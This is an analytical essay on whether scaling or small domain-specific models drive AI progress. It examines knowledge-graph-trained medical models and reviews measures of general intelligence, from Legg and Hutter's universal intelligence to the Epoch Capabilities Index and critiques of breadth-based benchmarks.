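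### Two predictions from 2025

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an early champion of the scaling hypothesis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was over. He expected a return to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He said that pretraining would run out of data, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He also said companies favoured scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. Defenders of scaling count this predictability in its favour, but if each company chooses the safest investment, the whole industry can end up working on one idea.

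Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that small models regularly outperform much larger ones. In 2024, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released only months earlier. Llama used roughly a fifth of the compute but was trained on about four times as much text, so the example shows both better use of compute and further scaling of data.

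A year later, pretraining is still improving, and OpenAI's loss figures show the improvement speeding up in 2026. That counts against anyone who expected the gains to stop. It counts less clearly against Sutskever and Hooker, who expected progress to come from new ideas tried on large computers, because loss can fall through new ideas as well as through scale.

### The supply of human text

Sutskever's point about data rests on simple arithmetic. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla formula, cutting the reducible loss to an eighth of Chinchilla's level would take over 400 trillion tokens.

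The usual reply is synthetic data, training material that a program generates. A language model can write as much text as anyone wants. But if later models train on that text carelessly, they lose rare facts and unusual phrasings with each generation and get worse, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Synthetic data is safest when something other than the model checks it. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, give the example of AlphaGeometry2, a DeepMind system for olympiad geometry. A program that applies rules of deduction produced 300 million examples for it, all verified. The proof language Lean also lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument, so a model can practise on new theorems indefinitely. Nobody has such a checker for a diagnosis or a legal opinion. If the supply of text does become a limit, it would probably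 affect fields like those most, and Belova and colleagues have designed their alternative for them.

### Domain-specific superintelligence

Belova and colleagues at Princeton want to replace the single large model with many small ones, each better than human experts in one domain. They call this domain-specific superintelligence, and they declare that they have applied for patents on parts of the method. In their view, general models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields come with explicit rules and building blocks. In other fields, somebody has to write the building blocks down first. Another possible explanation is that answers in mathematics and code are easy to check, and Belova and colleagues themselves note that fast progress has concentrated where verification is automatic.

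The building blocks are usually stored as a knowledge graph, which records facts as triples of two things and the relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, heart attack." Medicine already has large, expert-curated graphs. For fields without one, the group has built GraphMERT, a small model that proposes new triples from a sample graph and a collection of reliable documents. Each new triple can be traced to the passage that supports it. The group prefers this to asking a large language model, which may invent relations or reverse them.

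Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, turned a medical graph of 9,958 items and 44,561 links into a course of training. Their program picks a starting item, favouring those it has used least, and then moves at random along the links to items it has not yet visited. One such path has two links, or hops:

$$\text{adrenal cancer} \xleftarrow{\text{may treat}} \text{mitotane} \xrightarrow{\text{may cause}} \text{high cholesterol}$$

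A general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then writes an exam question that connects the two ends. In this example, a 45-year-old woman with advanced cancer of the adrenal gland starts the standard treatment. Six months later the disease is stable, but her cholesterol has risen sharply despite a low-fat diet. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from options that include high cortisol, a richer diet and a side effect of her medicine. The word "mitotane" never appears in the question, so to answer it by reasoning, a model has to recall that mitotane is the treatment and that it can raise cholesterol, then combine the two facts.

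Next, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the question and the path and writes out the reasoning from symptoms to answer. It is instructed not to mention that it has seen the path. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also wrote the questions, then check each item, and the program keeps only the items both accept. This produced 24,000 questions with worked reasoning, split evenly among paths of one, two and three hops.

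The group used these to fine-tune QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This took about 20 hours on eight chips. They named the result QwQ-Med-3.

### How well the medical model did

To test QwQ-Med-3, Dedhia and colleagues wrote 3,675 more questions in the same way, covering 15 branches of medicine and paths of two to five hops. The model beat the other open models by 10 to 20 points. It also beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the clearest gains in less common conditions such as congenital abnormalities. The untuned QwQ-32B got the mitotane question wrong after 3,672 tokens of reasoning.

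The comparison favours the new model in several ways. QwQ-Med-3 could answer each question up to 16 times and take a majority vote, while o3 and Gemini got one attempt. On other medical exams, voting raised its score by two or three points. The same model also generated the training and test questions from the same graph. Dedhia and colleagues removed training questions whose whole path appeared in the test, but deliberately kept those that shared part of one. They also graded difficulty by how often the untuned QwQ-32B failed, so they present its near-zero score on the hardest questions as a finding when it follows from the grading method.

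A better check is how the model does on exams that the group did not write. With majority voting for both models, the scores in per cent were:

| Exam | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing) | 87.09 | 85.39 | −1.70 |
| PubMedQA | 78.02 | 78.19 | +0.17 |
| MedMCQA | 71.62 | 73.25 | +1.63 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 91.56 | 92.90 | +1.34 |

The average gain is about a third of a point. Dedhia and colleagues reply that these exams mainly test recall, whereas theirs tests the ability to combine facts. They may be right, but a model that had become a superhuman doctor should do noticeably better on a doctors' licensing exam, and this one did slightly worse. It most likely learned the contents of one graph, and the patterns typical of the model that wrote the questions, much more than it learned medicine in general.

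Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, went on to train a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, by adding reinforcement learning. The graph itself helps to do the scoring. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The model's written reasoning earns up to 1.5 more, depending on how much of the path it mentions:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \min\left(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3,\ 1.5\right)$$

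Coverage is the share of the path's terms that appear in the reasoning. The 0.3 is a bonus for mentioning at least two, and a separate penalty discourages repetition. In the mitotane case, a response that names the cancer, the drug and the cholesterol and then answers correctly scores 1.6. A wrong answer that names all three still scores 0.5, while a correct answer that names none scores 0.1. The scheme therefore rewards using the expected words more than being right, but it seems to have worked, since overall accuracy rose from 76 per cent with fine-tuning alone to 84 per cent, on the same training questions.

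On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, the new model scored 59 per cent and QwQ-Med-3, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 50. Kansal and Jha report that the new model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leading general models when they ran the test, by the widest margin on long paths. Its highest score was 89 per cent, on five-hop questions, although it had trained only on paths of up to three hops. They take this as a sign that it had learned to combine facts, but it could also mean that longer paths do not make questions harder. Dedhia and colleagues had noticed that paths of more than three hops often run through weak or meaningless relations. The test also had only 225 five-hop questions.

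The quality of the questions matters too, since a language model determines which answers count as correct. One sample question in Kansal and Jha's paper describes a patient with normal levels of complement proteins, which are part of the immune system. The answer marked correct attributes the illness partly to overactive complement. Training on thousands of similar questions might teach a model to choose this answer, which a doctor might well reject.

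### From one specialist to a society of them

A single specialist model can't handle a problem that crosses domains, so Belova and colleagues propose a "society" of them. A small general model, the orchestrator, splits up the question. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might query models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. The kidney model has to run before the drug model, because the right dose depends on how well the kidneys work. The specialists may also query one another, and a last stage compares their answers, checks them against clinical guidelines and sends unresolved conflicts to a human.

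If this worked, it would have advantages over one large model. A hospital could update its specialist drug model when the guidelines changed without changing the others. Errors would be easier to trace, and most of the models could run on a phone or laptop. Belova and colleagues calculate that a model with 8 billion parameters uses only about 3 joules to answer a short prompt on a laptop.

Nobody has yet built the society of models that Dedhia and colleagues describe. The nearest evidence they offer is a routing system called MasRouter, which gained between 1.8 and 8.2 per cent by sending each task to a model of suitable size. The orchestrator is the weak point, since it has to identify which expertise a question needs without having much of it. If the woman on mitotane had asked only why her cholesterol was high, a small general model might have sent her question to the heart model and never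 to the cancer-drug model. The more knowledge an orchestrator needs to avoid such mistakes, the more it resembles the general model it was meant to replace. The method also needs a good graph for every domain, and Dedhia and colleagues acknowledge that law and banking have no standard ones.

Belova and colleagues express their aim as a formula for choosing the best model M:

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \frac{P(M)}{E(M) + \lambda\, C(M)}$$

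P is performance in the domain, E is energy use over the model's lifetime, C is financial cost and λ sets the weight given to cost. Taken literally, the formula can rank an inaccurate medical model above an accurate one. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time at a combined cost of 1 scores 0.30, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time at a combined cost of 4 scores 0.225. This is presumably unintended, since the text around the formula specifies expert-level performance. Ravindran's rule avoids the problem by fixing the required performance first and then minimising cost.

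### Falling prices and borrowed knowledge

Falling costs are a stronger argument for small models than anything in the medical results. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A business that needs only what last year's best model could do would waste money on today's best, and the smallest model that can do a given task keeps getting smaller.

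But small models often learn from large ones. The twenty hours it took to train QwQ-Med-3 do not include the training of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained at scale, or of the Gemini models that wrote all the questions and reasoning. Belova and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat models a hundred times its size at programming. Phi-1 was trained partly on textbooks and exercises that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written. Training a small model on a large model's output is known as distillation.

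Some of the fall in price therefore comes from earlier spending on frontier models. The rest comes from better algorithms and cheaper chips, and those improvements would presumably continue for a while even if nobody trained a larger model again. The 13-fold figure combines all of these, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly prices would fall without new large models to copy.

Distillation weakens the claim that specialists are a separate path, but it doesn't restore scaling as the default. One large model can be distilled into thousands of specialists. Even if the world needs a few very large models, it may not need as many companies competing to build them as it has now.

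### What the money would have bought elsewhere

Critics who say that scaling receives too much money are claiming that the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. Chollet makes this kind of claim when he says that OpenAI set back progress towards general intelligence, and so do defenders of scaling when they reply that it has produced more than its rivals. Although we can see what scaled models can do, nobody can observe what another method would have achieved with the same budget, because no other method has had one.

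The track record of the alternatives is poor evidence of their potential. A neglected method has fewer researchers, worse software and no chips designed for it, so it performs badly, which then becomes a reason to keep neglecting it. Hooker had earlier called one version of this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware, whether or not it is the better idea. Most of the field considered neural networks unpromising too for years before AlexNet, and a funder who ranked methods by results per dollar in 2005 would have cut them.

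When an alternative to scaling succeeds, the large laboratories adopt it. If training on knowledge graphs turns out to work, the next general model will train on them, and its score will appear as one more point on a scaling curve. It is hard even to say what caused the progress so far. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), an early attack on what it calls "brutal scaling", credits the open sharing of data, code and benchmarks, which lets thousands of people improve on one another's work. This sharing spread during the same years that compute grew, so the history alone can't separate their effects.

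The money also probably could not have moved to other AI research. Investors put billions into data centres because they expect to sell the product, and few would have given the same sum to research on uncertainty or cause and effect. Without larger models to fund, much of the private money might have gone outside AI altogether. It is easier to argue that scaling has an opportunity cost in public grants and researchers' time, since a doctoral student who spends five years on large language models cannot spend those years on other work.

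A funder could test a small part of the question by giving matched teams the same budget and deadline for one medical task, and barring half of them from using any general-purpose model or its output. The test would show what a specialist system can do without that help after a year or two. It would be weak evidence of what a rival approach might have become with fifteen years of the money and talent that neural networks have had since AlexNet.

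## The case for breadth as a measure of intelligence

Even a critic of scaling can measure progress by breadth, and psychologists have long tested human intelligence in a similar way. In 1905 Alfred Binet tested French children on 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits. Legg and Hutter recount in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the results predicted how well the children did at school. Modern IQ tests still combine scores on several kinds of problem.

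AI researchers came to breadth through narrow successes that led nowhere else. Mental arithmetic and a good memory for digits once seemed marks of a clever person, but both are trivial for a machine. Chess looked like a better test until IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves. As Legg and Hutter point out, Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. For any one task there may be a trick that works nowhere else. It is much harder to find a separate trick for each of a thousand tasks, so range seemed to distinguish intelligence from a single skill. (Chollet denies this for any list of tasks that developers know beforehand.)

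### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter drew on dozens of existing definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Υ, the agent's "universal intelligence", is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each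 multiplied by 2^(−K(μ)).

The weights are needed because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't all be weighted equally. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

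Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It would get a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple learning program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation. The program picks that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would be very bad at chess but would learn simple patterns in a vast number of environments, so its Υ is higher than Deep Blue's. A version that also remembers its previous moves scores higher still, because it can learn to alternate between two actions when only alternating is rewarded.

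An agent starts without knowing the rules of its environment and has to work them out from the rewards. Universal intelligence therefore measures adaptability as well as breadth, which the more practical measures that followed do to a lesser extent.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn Υ into a practical test. It is also unclear how well people would score on Υ. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they raise the possibility that some learning programs would not be far behind us.

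### Levels of performance and breadth

More practical measures replace the set of all environments with tasks that people do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed the best-known one in *Position: Levels of AGI*. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including a proposal that the language models of 2023 already qualified because they could discuss so many subjects. The group objected that range is not enough if the answers are unreliable, and drew up a grid with performance on one axis and breadth on the other. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

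| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
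| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Above the emerging level, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a chess program is compared with chess players. To count as a competent general system, an AI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 met this standard in short essays and simple programming but not in mathematics or factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues classed them as emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still places systems from around 2024 at that level.

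The grid has no list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can place a system on it unambiguously without one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from another Google DeepMind group that includes some of the same people, proposes a way to address this. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and keep the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. For each faculty, they would report the share of people the system outperformed.

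Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on each of ten faculties without combining the scores into a total, because a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some things that most people can do. They have not yet scored any real system. Good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

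### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines results from ten domains, each worth 10 points, into one score out of 100. It defines an AGI as an AI that does at least as well as an educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their ten domains on the rest.

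| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, finding hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
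| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, a choice critics dispute. A model that became superhuman at mathematics would still get only 10 points for it. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 across seven domains, but made no progress in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Someone who looked only at its reading, writing and mathematics would have seen no room for improvement.

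*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that psychologists drew up the list of domains before anyone tested these models, because a developer can't pick a favourable subset afterwards. But it also notes that a system can be broad in this sense by covering all the domains, even if it can't transfer its skills to new conditions.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its score of 57 is a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still takes its scores for a frontier model from the table by Hendrycks and colleagues. Updating the scores takes some work because the definition describes tasks for people to assess rather than an automatic test.

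### How a capability index works

Most models have taken only some of the available tests, which makes a simple average misleading. A model that took only hard tests would look worse than one that took only easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapting a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

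$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as examples. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent respectively. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capabilities.

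A made-up example shows how the method can compare models that share no test. Suppose every slope is 0.1 and we set model A's capability at 130.

1. Model A scores 50 per cent on test X, so X has a difficulty of 130.
2. Model B scores 73 per cent on X, which puts B 10 points above the test, at 140.
3. B scores only 27 per cent on test Y, so Y is 10 points above B, at 150.
4. Model C has taken only Y. It scores 50 per cent, so its capability is 150.

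C is 20 points ahead of A, and we know this only because B took both tests.

With real data, the slopes are also unknown and the scores never fit perfectly, so a program finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to qualify, because a score near zero or 100 reveals little about how far the model is from the benchmark's difficulty. Only differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index takes the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The result is therefore closer to a model's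 best performance than to what an ordinary user gets.

### Breadth without "intelligence"

The formula treats a model's ability as a single number, C, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Dhar and colleagues think breadth is worth measuring even if such a number corresponds to nothing real.

They distinguish three assumptions that people tend to run together when they call a model intelligent. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well at many tasks. Stability is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can stand for intelligence. Realism is the assumption that a single underlying capacity explains the scores. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

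$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

where f is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the mix of tasks that the model may face. E_G is its average score over that mix.

To show that generality does not depend on the other assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for its average performance across the three sports, and it learns to play them all. The second trains a robot only on handball and badminton, believing that these represent sport in general, and it fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" but finds that the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a fixed set of tasks or a hidden capacity, but not that those beliefs are false, because they decided how each robot would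 turn out.

They also offer as evidence that models' scores on ARC-AGI correspond poorly to users' preferences on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and to results on practical tasks such as picking out names in a text. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence is not a real property, since ARC-AGI's puzzles may measure it badly.

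Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences. Suppose that two models each pass half of all tasks, but one passes the easier half while the other succeeds and fails at random. The first is much easier to rely on. To capture this, they measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,(h - \bar{h})^2\, dh$$

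Here h is difficulty, ψ is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it passes. A high Γ is supposed to mean high generality. With ten levels of difficulty and a sum in place of the integral, the model that passes levels 1 to 5 has a Γ of 0.32, and the one with even odds at every level has 0.16. But a model that passes all ten levels gets 0.11, the lowest of the three, because its successes cover the widest range. Γ is therefore misleading on its own, and the whole curve of success against difficulty is a safer guide.

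Their statistical argument for broad testing is more convincing. If evaluators draw tasks independently from the mix Q, averaging over n tasks reduces the error by a factor of √n, so 16 tasks give a quarter of the error of one. Extra questions on a single task only give a more precise measure of the model's ability at that task. Real benchmarks are not independent draws, though. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the real gain in accuracy is smaller than √n.

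Dhar and colleagues argue that breadth matters even to a hospital that only needs a system to read X-rays, because narrow systems tend to fail when the work changes. They also argue that good models being good at most things does not prove that intelligence is real, because tasks overlap in what they demand, and that overlap could be enough to make the scores rise together.

### What breadth measures are useful for

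The simplest use of an index is to compare models over long periods, since it covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Small gaps in score mean little because the scores are uncertain. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was about 158 to 170.

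The ranking does not seem to depend much on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with another built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because newer models do better on nearly every test.

Comparing models with people is harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both patterns, so the post uses four scales.

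Breadth measures also help with forecasting. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict models' time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for 18 benchmarks used individually.

They also found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the original scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the current one. The conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its method, but the trend seems to have continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 the following April, a pace of about 16 points a year. A forecast based on the trend in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because progress sped up when reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Ho and colleagues tested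 an automatic method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data. It typically caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed.

Finally, an index can help detect narrow over-training. Evaluators can use a model's overall capability to calculate its expected score on each benchmark, then look for large gaps between expected and actual scores. If a model with a capability of 140 scored 60 per cent on ARC-AGI instead of the expected 25, its developer might have trained it heavily on similar puzzles, or the answers might have leaked into its training text. Ho and colleagues found milder cases. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. They consider this weak evidence that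 the companies train for different things. But the method works only if the extra training is narrow, because training for all 41 benchmarks would raise a model's index without leaving a gap.

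## The case against breadth as the measure of intelligence

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on each of 40 benchmarks. That is good evidence that it will do well on more questions of the same kinds. People usually also conclude that the model would do about as well on untested tasks, that it could learn new ones, or that it is intelligent. Critics of breadth object to these further conclusions. Their objections are largely independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

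### Choosing and weighting the tasks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, think "general" benchmarks are like the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. In the book, Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper's main examples of such benchmarks are ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English tasks that its designers presented as a test of general language understanding.

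GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing problems and awkward formats. They ended up with two tasks about single sentences, two about whether sentences mean the same thing, and four or so about what follows from a text. ImageNet's designers took their categories from a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45 per cent of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. Other researchers found that Hindi searches for words like "wedding" and "spice" would have produced a very different collection.

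Better designers can fix some of this. Raji and colleagues complain that nobody chose the tasks systematically or from a theory of cognitive abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues have since done exactly that with their ten domains. But even a perfect list leaves open how much each task should count. Here are two imaginary systems, scored in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
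|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| System B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. A has the higher arithmetic mean, and B has the higher geometric mean. Which mean is appropriate depends on the work. If each job needs only one of the skills, and the four kinds of job are equally common, A will complete more jobs. If every job needs all four skills in turn, and the scores are independent chances of success, A will complete 7 per cent of jobs and B 18 per cent.

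Adding a test can also change the ranking, even if the formula stays the same. If a fifth task tests the same skill as Task 4 and both systems repeat their Task 4 scores, A's ordinary average drops to 58 and B's stays at 65. GPT-5 scored 57 on Hendrycks's ten domains, but it would have scored zero with a geometric mean because it got no points for storing long-term memories.

Averaging test scores also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone checking whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99 per cent.

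Defenders of breadth can reply that many comparisons come out the same under any weights. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks's domains, so no weighting of those domains could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights matter when each system is better at something, as is usual when people compare rival models from the same year, or a model with a person. Even then, a measure can be useful without being neutral. Statisticians have no neutral basket of goods for measuring inflation, so they use one that reflects what households buy. In the average that Dhar and colleagues propose, the mix of tasks plays the role of the basket.

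On this view, a claim of generality is incomplete until it specifies the mix of tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally requires every such claim to specify the tasks, how often each occurs, the scoring method and the resources allowed. He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can destroy a system's generality. If 1 per cent of the tasks are replaced, an average score can't move by more than one percentage point, so the system can only go from "general" to "not general" if it was already close to the pass mark. Slightly rewording every task is more dangerous, since a brittle system might fail all of them.

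### A list that includes everything

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, avoids the problem of choosing tasks by including every environment that a computer could simulate. But its weights depend on the length of each environment's shortest program, which depends in turn on the programming language, or in theorists' terms on the reference machine. For predicting a sequence of symbols, the choice does limited harm, since a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no such protection for an agent that acts. (Hutter is also one of the two inventors of the measure.)

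The proof uses a trap, which can be built for any agent. The trap is an environment that gives no reward, forever, after that agent's first move and full reward, forever, after any other first move. A computer can simulate this environment, so it is on the list. We can then choose a programming language in which the trap has a very short program and every other environment's program is 10 bits longer than before. The other environments keep about a thousandth of their old weight, and the trap takes up nearly all the rest. The agent then scores about 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores about 0.999.

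This works even against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective.

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a language. Critics agree that these machines are unnatural, but no one has managed to say which machine is natural. In 2010, Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring a language to be easy to translate into a standard one doesn't settle the matter, because someone still has to choose the standard. If everyone settled on an ordinary language such as Python, traps would probably not dominate the score, but switching to another ordinary language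 could still change which of two similar agents is rated more intelligent.

Some critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

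### Skill that developers can buy

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and weights, a high score would not show how the system achieved it. As Chollet warned, developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game. Adding more examples from one game would raise its score on that game without making it better at a different one.

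OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this in practice. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

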